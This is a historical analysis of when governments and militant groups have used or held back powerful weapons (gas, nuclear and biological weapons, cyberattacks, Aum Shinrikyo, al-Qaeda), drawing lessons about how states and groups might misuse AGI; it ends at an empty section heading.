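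In the third case, that November, Soviet artillery shelled Mainila, a village on the Soviet side of the Finnish border. Moscow blamed Finland, claimed that its soldiers had died and renounced the two countries' non-aggression pact. Finland proposed a joint inquiry. The Soviet Union invaded four days after the shelling, and the League expelled it in December. Decades later, the Russian historian Pavel Aptekar examined the daily reports of the Soviet units in the area and found no record of losses.

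All three lies were poor, but the attacks went ahead anyway. The planners wanted a story for newspapers at home and perhaps to make other countries hesitate for a few days. Governments like these would have gained little from the undetectable forgeries that many people now worry AI will make possible. Such forgeries would be more useful to a leader who needs the consent of a parliament, an ally or a reluctant general.

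The need for approval has stopped at least one such plan. In March 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed staging attacks and blaming them on Cuba to justify an invasion. Unlike the officers in Manchuria, who could act on their own, the Joint Chiefs needed approval from the Kennedy administration, which did not adopt the proposal. The public learned of the plan, known as Operation Northwoods, only in the 1990s.

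### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and destroyed Hiroshima with one on August 6 and Nagasaki with another on August 9. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nine states now have them. South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

Governments with nuclear weapons had many opportunities to use them. By one widely used list, they fought sixteen wars against states without nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2010. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, and neither used a nuclear weapon. The weapons also did not always deter the other side. Communist China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973.

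The closest precedent for a monopoly on AGI is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power. Burdette and Demelash thought a state would be more likely to start a war to keep an AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. The United States expected the Soviet Union to catch up eventually but did not attack, even when the Soviets blockaded Berlin in 1948. However, it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. A government that believed its AGI could prevent any retaliation would be in a stronger position than Truman was.

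Leaders have come closer to using nuclear weapons than the number of actual uses suggests. In a chapter on assessing nuclear risk from case studies, Bennett identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it, and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. In *The Changing Political Utility of Nuclear Weapons*, Black studied nuclear threats between 1970 and 2010 and found that they continued while the tradition of non-use grew stronger. A government can therefore use a weapon politically for decades without firing it.

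### Chemical weapons

Both sides used gas in the First World War, and it killed about 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but allowed states to keep stocks, and the main powers built up large ones. In the Second World War they did not use gas on the battlefields of Europe. Germany also had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked. German experts wrongly advised Hitler that the Allies probably had them too, and Allied bombers could in any case have gassed German cities. Hitler never used nerve agents against Allied forces, even as he lost the war.

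Moral revulsion is a poor explanation, since the same government murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers. Similarly, Japan's army used gas against Chinese troops, who had no gas of their own, but largely refrained from using it against the Americans, whose president had publicly promised to retaliate.

Under Saddam Hussein, Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 but lost the initiative by 1982. It used chemical weapons from 1983 until the war ended in 1988, first to break up Iranian offensives and later to support its own. In March 1988 it also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, inside Iraq, killing several thousand people. Iran could not retaliate on that scale, and other governments did little to punish Iraq.

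In 1991 Iraq still had chemical weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. The United States had hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons on ships and air bases in the region, according to MERIP's *Nuclear Counterproliferation in the Middle East* (1995). Fear of retaliation is the most natural explanation, though the coalition troops' protective equipment and the short ground war, which lasted only four days, may also have contributed.

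The Syrian government began using chemical weapons when it was losing ground in the civil war. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Syria denied responsibility. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possessing or using chemical weapons, and handed over the stocks it declared. International investigators found that the government used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, by which time it was winning the war. It may have concluded from the Ghouta attack that it could survive being found out.

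Eight states have declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Of these, only Iraq and Syria are known to have used chemical weapons on a large scale since 1945. Egypt, which never joined the convention, used gas in Yemen in the 1960s against opponents who had no chemical weapons.

### Biological weapons

Japan is the only state known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in modern war. Between 1940 and 1942 its army spread plague and other diseases in several parts of China, while its scientists killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. Nobody knows how many people died in the outbreaks. The 1942 campaign reportedly also made thousands of Japanese soldiers ill. In March 1945 the army's chief of staff, Umezu Yoshijirō, reportedly cancelled a plan to attack the United States with disease, even though Japan was losing badly by then.

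The Soviet Union built a huge biological arsenal but is not known to have used it in war. It signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, after the United States had ended its own offensive programme. It then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. When anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments understood the size of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

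A government that breaks a ban to possess a weapon may still be unwilling to use it. It may want the weapon as insurance against an enemy it believes has the same one. The Soviet case is a warning for any agreement to limit AGI, because inspectors would have to find the forbidden work, but it is weak evidence that a state that cheats intends to attack.

### Destructive cyber operations

The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site, in 2010, according to The Express Tribune's *US attack*. Republic World's *Explained*, like most accounts, calls it a joint American and Israeli operation, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. The operators disguised the sabotage as mechanical failure, and outsiders discovered the worm only after it had spread beyond the plant. The American journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Washington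 wanted the worm partly to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb Iran, so it may have helped to delay an open attack.

In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software, later named NotPetya, in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The software looked like criminal ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their data. It spread far beyond Ukraine, paralysing the shipping company Maersk among others, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Eight months later the United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility. Western governments responded with sanctions and indictments rather than military force.

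Dozens of governments have military hacking units, yet few have caused physical destruction or damage on NotPetya's scale. These units mostly spy, and they could no longer spy on an enemy's network if they wrecked it. Governments may also hold back because cyberattacks are hard to control. Stuxnet spread beyond its target, and NotPetya hit companies in Russia too.

### Attacks on other states' nuclear programmes

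A state can also attack a rival to stop it from getting a weapon. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects all known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that did not yet have the bomb. It counts a government as having seriously considered an attack if leaders authorised one that did not go ahead or asked another country to help with one, or if cabinet-level officials argued for one in private. A follow-up by Kreps and Fuhrmann, *Attacking the Atom*, counts 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007.

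Most of these attacks on nuclear facilities took place within wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German nuclear project. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in the 1991 Gulf War and again in 1993 and 1998. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, classed only two attacks as peacetime attacks, both by Israel, against Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007.

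Governments also considered many attacks they never carried out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes more than ten, often with some indication of what stopped them.

| Government that considered it | Target | When | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Officials judged the military costs too high |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | The United States would not help |
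| Libya | Israel | 1981 | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–1987 | Officials feared international condemnation, among other things |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | The likely cost, and then a negotiated deal |
| United States | Syria | 2007 | President Bush expected "severe blowback" |

India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved plans for one attack on Pakistan, but it was called off at the last minute. William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, later wrote that the administration had been "prepared to risk a war" over North Korea's nuclear programme. Unlike the other cases, the Syrian one ended in an attack, because Israel bombed the reactor after Bush declined to.

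A history of violent conflict between two states made an attack, or serious thought of one, much more likely. In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model, the estimate for this factor was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate nearly three times its standard error would rarely arise by chance. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the model on the original data and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. Authoritarian states were also more likely to be targets. Fuhrmann notes that every attack on a non-nuclear state was against an undemocratic one, although several democracies built the bomb or considered building it.

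In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported findings that challenge the idea that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers. This is hard to reconcile with what Bush and the Indian officials said. Perhaps leaders cite these risks when they already doubt the threat, but accept them when they think their country's survival is at stake. It's also possible that deterrence has a real effect that didn't show up in the data because there were so few attacks.

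A country seems most likely to be attacked shortly before it acquires nuclear weapons. According to a cross-national analysis on the Rising Powers Initiative's site, the risk of attack rises as a country nears the bomb and falls sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for countries that never tried. The commitment problem would produce this pattern. With AGI, that point may be harder to recognise, since nothing like a test explosion would mark success.

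### Iran in June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel launched a surprise attack on Iran, which Israeli officials justified by citing an imminent threat (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). According to IDSA's *The Israel–Iran War and the Nuclear Factor*, the attack damaged sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Arak, and killed nine nuclear scientists and Iran's top military commanders. On June 22, the United States joined the war with 125 aircraft and struck Natanz, Isfahan and the underground site at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel during the twelve-day conflict.

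In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than the news coverage implied. They reasoned that Israel and Iran had never fought each other openly, and that bombing would achieve little because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, some perhaps unknown. Israel and Iran then exchanged direct strikes in 2024, which made an attack more likely by the pair's own finding about past conflict. The spread of sites did not stop Israel and the United States from attacking. Soon after the strikes, the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets* reported that Israel appeared to have spared the stockpile of nuclear fuel at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* quotes Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as saying that the strikes on nuclear sites could not achieve "anything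 significant". He had a motive to play down the damage, but the strikes did not prevent another war on Iran, which began in 2026.

Expected success may therefore be a weak guide to whether a state will attack a rival's AI programme. Assurances of peaceful use may also do little to prevent an attack. Israel bombed Osiraq even though France had supplied it for peaceful purposes and international inspectors monitored it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort to build a nuclear weapon.

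### Weapons that leaders turned down

In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. It would also have drawn labour and raw materials away from other arms. Hitler wanted conquest and had some access to the science, but he preferred other weapons. The reasons were almost entirely practical, so the decision does not suggest that he would have refrained from using a bomb if he had had one.

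The Allies did not know this. Many scientists on the American project, including refugees from Nazism, believed they were racing Hitler, and the first Allied raid on the Norwegian plant came five months after the German decision. In 1958 Soviet leaders chose not to build long-range missiles in large numbers, but American intelligence predicted hundreds and by 1961 had found four. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned. Governments have armed, sabotaged and invaded over weapons that the other side had abandoned or decided not to build in large numbers.

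### Why governments held back

Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for why Germany and Japan held back in the Second World War, and why Iraq did in 1991. It is a weaker explanation for American restraint in 1991, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf.

Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), used such cases to argue that a moral prohibition had grown up around nuclear weapons. She argued that leaders came to see the bomb as a weapon that a decent country does not use first, and that even leaders who disagreed had to take this view into account. The best evidence is that in 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the prohibition in private and wanted to get rid of it.

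A taboo in this sense can restrain even a leader who is only weighing gains against losses. According to MERIP, Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that American commanders in the Gulf War considered openly threatening nuclear use but dropped the idea because the political damage would outweigh the military gains. The threat would have been politically damaging because many other people thought nuclear use was wrong. But a leader who holds back for this reason might act differently if the gains were larger or the public less hostile, and surveys suggest that many citizens would approve of nuclear use in some circumstances.

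Governments may have had little to gain from using these weapons. Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence theory, points out that historians increasingly attribute Japan's surrender to the Soviet entry into the war on August 9, 1945, and argues that attacks on civilians almost never work. Other historians still think the bombs played a large part. Powell recalled in his memoirs that destroying a single Iraqi division spread across the desert would have taken many small nuclear weapons. Gas is also unreliable against troops with masks, and an epidemic can spread to the army that started it. But low usefulness can't be the full explanation, because Iraq kept using gas for five years and evidently thought it worked.

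These explanations apply to AGI to different degrees. Fear of retaliation would still restrain an attacker that expected its victim to identify it. A taboo would be much harder to establish, because people can agree on what counts as exploding a nuclear bomb, whereas a military might use AGI for everything from planning supplies to choosing targets. Few officers would consider AGI useless, either. On this reasoning, the long restraint in using nuclear weapons is less reassuring about AGI than it first seems.

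### The circumstances in which they used them

Governments might be most willing to use a powerful weapon when the victim cannot retaliate with a similar one, when a war is going badly, or when they can deny using it. The best-known cases fit these conditions to different degrees.

| Use | Could the victim reply in kind? | Was the user's war going badly? | Did the user hide or deny it? |
|---|---|---|---|
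| Germany, gas on the western front, 1915 | Yes, within months | Stalemate | No |
| Italy, gas in Ethiopia, 1935–1936 | No | Slowly, for a time | Yes |
| Japan, disease in China, 1940–1942 | No | Stalemate | Yes |
| United States, atomic bombs, 1945 | No | No | No |
| Iraq, gas against Iran, 1983–1988 | Not on that scale | At first | In part |
| Syria, sarin, 2013 and 2017 | No | In 2013 | Yes |
| Stuxnet, about 2010 | Not at the time | No open war | Yes |
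| NotPetya, 2017 | Not on that scale | Stalemate | Yes |

The clearest pattern is that seven of the eight victims could not retaliate with the same kind of weapon. This shows that users mostly pick weak victims, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a strong state uses such a weapon when it faces a weak one. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite all those wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states. A victim's inability to retaliate in kind therefore seems almost necessary for use but far from sufficient.

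Desperation predicts the use of powerful weapons less well than the theory that leaders gamble to stay in power would suggest. Iraq and Syria first turned to gas when they were in trouble, but both kept using it when they were winning, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on an almost beaten enemy. Germany in 1945 is the hardest case for the theory, because Hitler faced certain ruin and had nerve agents but did not use them.

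Six of the eight users hid or denied what they did, at least in part. Even a denial that nobody believes may be enough, as Russia and Syria found, because it gives other governments an excuse not to act, and they often want one. A government or group with AGI may therefore not need to hide its role completely. But the intended victims were rarely countries strong enough to retaliate, so these cases can't show how well denial would work against a rival with its own AGI.

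### Gaps in the record

We know about the Soviet biological programme largely because a scientist defected, and about South Africa's bombs because its president announced in 1993 that the country had dismantled them. Other programmes may have ended without a defector or an announcement. Secret use of a weapon would be even harder to discover. If the Stuxnet worm had not spread beyond the Natanz enrichment plant, Iranian engineers might have kept blaming faulty parts for the damage. Plans that leaders rejected are also easier to find in countries that open their archives, so American cases are probably overrepresented among the known ones.

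The cases are few, and some involve the same governments. Israel carried out both peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes before 2025 and began the attack of that year. Iraq is counted as an attacker, a target and a user of gas. The sixteen attacks on nuclear programmes therefore amount to far fewer than sixteen independent tests of what governments will do. Any annual rate calculated from the decades without nuclear use has the same problem.

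The nuclear record offers the least evidence about the period that matters most for AGI, when only one government has it. The United States used the bomb twice within a month of first testing it, in a war already under way, and didn't use it again during four more years as the only nuclear power. If the first test had succeeded a year later, after Japan's surrender, the United States might never have used the bomb, or might have first used it in Korea.

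## Militant groups that tried to start wars or kill on a mass scale

A militant group that wants a war between states usually has to provoke it, because few groups could fight such a war themselves. Attacks by small groups have led to several wars and near-wars, but it is often unclear whether the attackers intended this. Other groups have tried to kill large numbers of people directly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

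### Attacks that led to war, or nearly did

On June 28, 1914, Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and within days most of Europe's great powers were fighting. There is little evidence that the conspirators intended this. Princip told the court that he wanted to free the South Slavs from Austria and unite them, and he later told a prison psychiatrist that he could not believe the world war was a result of the assassination. The head of Serbian military intelligence, who helped arm the conspirators, reportedly hoped that the killing would postpone an Austrian attack. Instead, it gave an opportunity to men who already wanted war, such as Austria's chief of staff, who had urged war on Serbia about 25 times in 1913 alone.

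Al-Qaeda's leaders later claimed that they had meant the attacks of September 11, 2001, to draw the United States into a long war. In a 2004 video, Osama bin Laden boasted of how easily he could provoke the Americans and said he would bleed them into bankruptcy. American troops were already in Afghanistan and Iraq by then, so he had good reason to present this as his plan. Nelly Lahoud, who studied the papers that American forces took from his house in 2011, concluded in *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022) that he had expected Americans to protest and their government to pull out of Muslim countries. Instead, the United States invaded Afghanistan, destroyed al-Qaeda's camps and drove its Taliban hosts from power for twenty years. If Lahoud is right, bin Laden badly misjudged how the United States would respond, and better advice, from an AGI or anyone else, might have led him to call off the attack.

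The evidence of intent is much stronger in Iraq. In January 2004 the coalition took custody of a courier carrying a 17-page letter to al-Qaeda's leaders, according to *Coalition Releases Letter Meant for al Qaeda* (Banusiewicz, 2004). Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian who led a Sunni militant group in Iraq, wrote the letter. His strategy was to defeat the Americans by starting a total war between the country's Sunni and Shia Muslims, according to *The Islamic State Planned For Sectarian War in Iraq From the Beginning* (Orton, 2017). He proposed attacking Shia leaders and holy places, and hoped that "dragging them into a sectarian war" would rouse the Sunnis, according to the translation quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Divide and conquer*. He wanted the war to begin before the Americans handed power to an Iraqi government that June, according to an editorial by the US broadcaster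 VOA.

The Bush administration had an interest in publicising such a letter, and some people doubted that it was real. But the historian Juan Cole, a frequent critic of the administration, concluded that it did come from Zarqawi, who had probably dictated the ideas to a better-educated scribe (Cole 2004). Zarqawi's later actions also fit the letter. His group bombed Shia pilgrims in March 2004 and destroyed the dome of a Shia shrine at Samarra in February 2006. Shia clerics had held back most of their followers for two years, but after Samarra many took revenge, and the civil war that followed killed tens of thousands of people. Zarqawi got the war he wanted, but it did not have the result he wanted. Shia militias drove Sunnis out of much of Baghdad, and many Sunni tribes joined the Americans against his group.

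Hamas, which governed Gaza, also seems to have wanted a wider war when it attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and killed about 1,200 people. Minutes of Hamas leaders' meetings, seized by the Israeli army and published by The New York Times, indicate that the leaders delayed the attack while they tried to persuade Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah to join. Hezbollah began firing on Israel the day after the attack, though on a limited scale, and the conflict later spread to Iran. Israel's war in Gaza killed tens of thousands of Palestinians and most of the leaders who had planned the attack.

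Three attacks in India led to crises with Pakistan, but the attackers' intentions are much less clear. After gunmen stormed the Indian parliament in December 2001, India blamed groups based in Pakistan and sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to the border, but did not attack. In November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani group, killed 166 people in Mumbai, and India again did not attack. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. This time India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, and the two nuclear powers fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

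Some analysts suspect that the attackers wanted war in 2001, because Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face India just as al-Qaeda's fighters were fleeing Afghanistan. But the fact that al-Qaeda benefited is only weak evidence that anyone planned it. David Headley, who scouted the targets in Mumbai, told Indian investigators that Lashkar-e-Taiba was losing members to the war in Afghanistan and needed a spectacular operation to keep them. A group that claimed the Pahalgam attack, then withdrew the claim, complained about outsiders settling in Kashmir. Pakistan's intelligence service has long supported some of these groups, so their willingness to start a war is also hard to separate from the state's.

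Far-right "accelerationists" are the most open about wanting war and have had the least success. They believe that violence can hasten the collapse of society and set off a race war. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 wrote that he had chosen guns partly to inflame the American dispute over gun ownership and push the United States towards civil war. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons within weeks. No war followed, but several later killers cited him as an inspiration. Brandon Russell, a founder of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, received a 20-year sentence in 2025 for plotting to attack Baltimore's electricity supply. There is little reason to doubt these men's stated aims, although manifestos are also propaganda.

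None of these attackers is known to have framed a government that had nothing to do with them. Those who set off fighting between states had real links to the country that suffered the retaliation, or the retaliating country believed they did. AGI that could fabricate such a link would let groups without one try to start a catalytic war, and we can't tell from history how many would. The attacks led to war only where a government or a rival community was ready to fight. India's responses grew harsher between 2001 and 2025, so a provocation that failed in one decade might have worked in the next. Thousands of other attacks provoked no war, and we rarely ask whether the people behind them had hoped for one.

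### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, began as a Japanese yoga group. Asahara Shōkō founded it in 1984 with fifteen followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, and at first taught that enough enlightened people could save the world from catastrophe. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says he came to believe that the catastrophe was inevitable and that only the cult would survive it, and eventually that the cult should hasten it.

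Aum's violence grew out of its leaders' efforts to hide the death of a follower during religious exercises in 1988. They had another follower murdered when he threatened to reveal it, and later in 1989 members killed a lawyer who was investigating the cult, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara justified the murders with a doctrine called *poa*, which held that killing people could save them from bad karma and give them a better rebirth. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier, and made it harder for the dozen or so members who carried them out to leave. In February 1990 the cult's candidates lost badly in parliamentary elections and the press mocked them. Within weeks Aum was setting up laboratories for biological weapons.

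Aum Shinrikyo had unusual resources for an attempt at mass killing. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about 1,100 of whom lived in its communes, and more members in Russia. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put its assets at more than $1 billion and found that it had recruited scientists. Its senior members included a heart surgeon, a physicist and an organic chemist.

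Aum used these resources erratically. Its members repeatedly spread what they hoped were deadly biological agents around Tokyo, and apparently harmed nobody. They bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and went to Belgrade to study the inventor Nikola Tesla's ideas about causing earthquakes. In June 1994 they used sarin in Matsumoto against judges handling a case that involved the cult, and killed seven people. On March 20, 1995, they released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Asahara had learned that the police were about to raid the cult, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project considers it more likely that he wanted to disrupt the police than to start his cosmic war.

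Asahara was willing to see a great many people die, but sources disagree about whether Aum also wanted a war. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that Aum made its weapons either to be ready for a war between Japan and the United States or to start one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*, a Senate investigator citing Japanese sources said that the cult might have tried to instigate such a war in the autumn of 1995. The CIA's *Possible Threats by Aum Shinrikyo to US Interests* (1995) instead emphasises Asahara's ambition to rule Japan. In this account, he expected the public to turn to him after a disaster and wanted weapons to make his prophecies come true. The CIA's *Terrorism Review* (1995) treats his attacks on the United States as a ruse to hide this plan.

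Police arrested hundreds of members after the subway attack, and Japan executed Asahara and twelve others in 2018. The cult's persistence matters more to the question about AGI than its death toll does. It kept trying through years of failure, so it was mostly lack of skill that limited the number of deaths. An AGI that corrected its scientists' mistakes could have made it much deadlier. Aum also preferred exotic weapons when ordinary ones might have killed more people for less money, and a group with that preference may well be drawn to AGI. But Bleek warns against generalising from such a strange case, and no other group in the decades since has put comparable effort into biological weapons.

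### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda wanted unconventional weapons too, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) recounts that after invading Afghanistan, American forces found laboratories, plans for chemical and biological weapons, and evidence of contacts with Pakistani nuclear scientists. Harmouch, who runs a security consultancy that works for the US government, argues that al-Qaeda had both the intent and the technical ability to attack the United States with such weapons, and that only relentless pressure from American and allied intelligence services stopped it. She thinks the intent remains but the pressure has eased.

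The evidence of al-Qaeda's intent is good, but the group was probably further from success than Harmouch suggests. She writes that it paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan and that the material tested as genuine. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, concluded that it was bogus. She also cites José Padilla, an American whom al-Qaeda supposedly sent home in 2002 to build a radiological bomb. By the US Justice Department's own account, al-Qaeda's planners doubted that he could do it and steered him towards blowing up apartment buildings. Prosecutors never charged him over the radiological plan.

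The group's spending also suggests that these weapons were not its priority. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, set aside a few thousand dollars to start a chemical and biological programme, according to files that the journalist Alan Cullison found on a computer in Kabul. The September 11 attacks cost al-Qaeda $400,000 to $500,000. In the same files, Zawahiri admitted that he and his colleagues had noticed the weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Bleek reports that Asahara, by contrast, decided after his failures that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Public warnings about AGI could give some groups the idea of misusing it, as they did with Zawahiri and these weapons, though he and Asahara both already wanted to kill large numbers of people.

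Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, the forerunner of Islamic State, carried out about 20 chlorine attacks between October 2006 and June 2007 and then stopped, perhaps because it could no longer get supplies or was losing ground. Islamic State took up chemical weapons again in 2014, after capturing much of Iraq and Syria. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, counted possibly 37 attacks there, with only a handful of confirmed deaths. The Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* reports that the research firm IHS Markit counted at least 76 over three years. IHS Markit's *Islamic State chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria* (2017) places 48 of these in Iraq and 28 in Syria. Its data came from local news and social media, and Binder and his colleagues found many such reports unreliable or false.

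Islamic State was plainly willing to use chemical weapons, but it preferred other weapons and kept quiet about its chemical attacks, though it usually advertised its cruelty. Binder and his colleagues read more than 80 issues of its publications and found no mention of chemical attacks in those that appeared soon after one. They also surveyed 77 attacks and plots outside Iraq and Syria and found no chemical device in any of them. The one clear exception abroad came in 2017, when a handler in Syria directed two brothers in Sydney to prepare a chemical attack after they had failed to get a bomb onto an airliner. Police arrested them before they could carry it out. The researchers suggest that the leadership found chemical weapons ineffective or feared that they would disgust its supporters. American Security Today's *ISIS's Chemical Weapons Capability Degraded, Says IHS Markit* reports that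 IHS Markit thought the group used them mainly to frighten people, since they were no deadlier than its ordinary weapons.

### How often groups try

The fullest record of such attempts is a database called POICN. Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced it in *Pick Your POICN* with 517 events from 1990 to 2017, ranging from early plots to completed attacks. *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgent groups, reports that 224 of these events (43%) involved the use of a weapon. In *Foundational Datasets*, Binder (2025) extended the database to 2024. It now holds 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks.

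| Ideology | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Left wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |

The last column does not measure how many people each kind of group was ready to kill. Many of the anti-abortion attacks, for example, used a foul-smelling chemical to close clinics. The differences also depend on how early the police caught each plot and how often groups whose plans failed went unnoticed.

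Only 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23%, are known to have killed anyone with the unconventional weapon. Binder counts 546 such deaths in 35 years, which is probably too low because 28 attacks have no reliable figure. By comparison, the September 11 hijackers killed 2,979 people in one morning, according to the Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers*. Attempts to get nuclear material made up 3% of the events, and the last biological attack with anything other than a toxin was in 2011. The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, although relevant knowledge and equipment have become easier to obtain.

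Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State caused the main surges in attacks, and at least 43% of all attacks took place during an insurgency. A base rate from this record therefore largely measures how often a group like those three appears. The deadliest individuals may not come from ideological groups at all. In a companion database that goes back to 1932, Binder found 12 people acting alone who had each killed five or more people with these weapons, for a total of 203 deaths, and all 12 had a criminal motive.

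*Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) found that groups were more likely to pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons if they had allies or were based in authoritarian countries with strong links to the world economy. It found no significant relationship with religious ideology, although earlier case studies had suggested one. This does not rule out a link for apocalyptic cults, because most groups in the religious category have no wish to end the world. A later brief, summarised in START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit*, found that insurgent groups pursuing these weapons tended to be well connected, based in wealthy countries and already very lethal. The same factors did not necessarily predict which groups acquired them.

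### Do militant groups take up new weapons?

Researchers disagree about how readily militant groups innovate, and the answer affects whether a group with access to AGI would prefer it to a bomb. One side argues that most groups are conservative because guns and explosives are cheap, familiar to members, and reliable at producing the publicity that groups want. A failed experiment, by contrast, wastes money and may expose the group to the police. Binder's data offer some support for this view. Of 32 unconventional plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 led to a plan for a conventional attack instead.

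The other side points to innovations that spread quickly. Hezbollah made suicide bombing famous in Lebanon in 1983, and within twenty years groups from Sri Lanka to Chechnya had copied it. Horowitz (2010) asked why some groups adopted it and others did not in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*. Suicide attacks cost little, but they require a group to recruit, train and think differently. Older groups with settled ways of working, such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA, never adopted them in this form. Younger groups adopted them more easily, especially if they had ties to a group that already used them. Members of Hamas learned from Hezbollah after Israel deported about 400 Palestinians to Lebanon in 1992, and Hamas carried out its first suicide bombing the next year.

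Drones spread in a similar way. Islamic State bought commercial models, armed them and publicized the results heavily in its propaganda, though it had kept silent about gas. Harmouch reports that al-Qaeda's branches in Yemen, Somalia and the Sahel have since moved from experimenting with drones to attacking with them.

The two sides are writing about different weapons. Groups have been slow to take up weapons that are hard to make and have disappointed those who used them, and quick to take up cheap ones that an ally has shown to work. AGI would resemble a commercial drone more than a nerve agent, because companies would build it and the user would need little training. Groups such as Boko Haram have begun to use today's AI. By Horowitz's reasoning, young and well-connected groups would adopt AGI first, and established ones might follow if it suited their habits. Most would probably use it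 for what they already do, such as recruiting, raising money and planning ordinary attacks. Quick adoption would therefore be weak evidence of how many groups want a war, but it would give the few that do access to AGI.

Status is another reason to adopt a weapon. NDU Press (2018) suggests that acquiring weapons of mass destruction might raise a group's standing among its rivals. If so, groups that had shown no interest in AGI could imitate the first group to claim a spectacular success with it.

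### What holds most groups back

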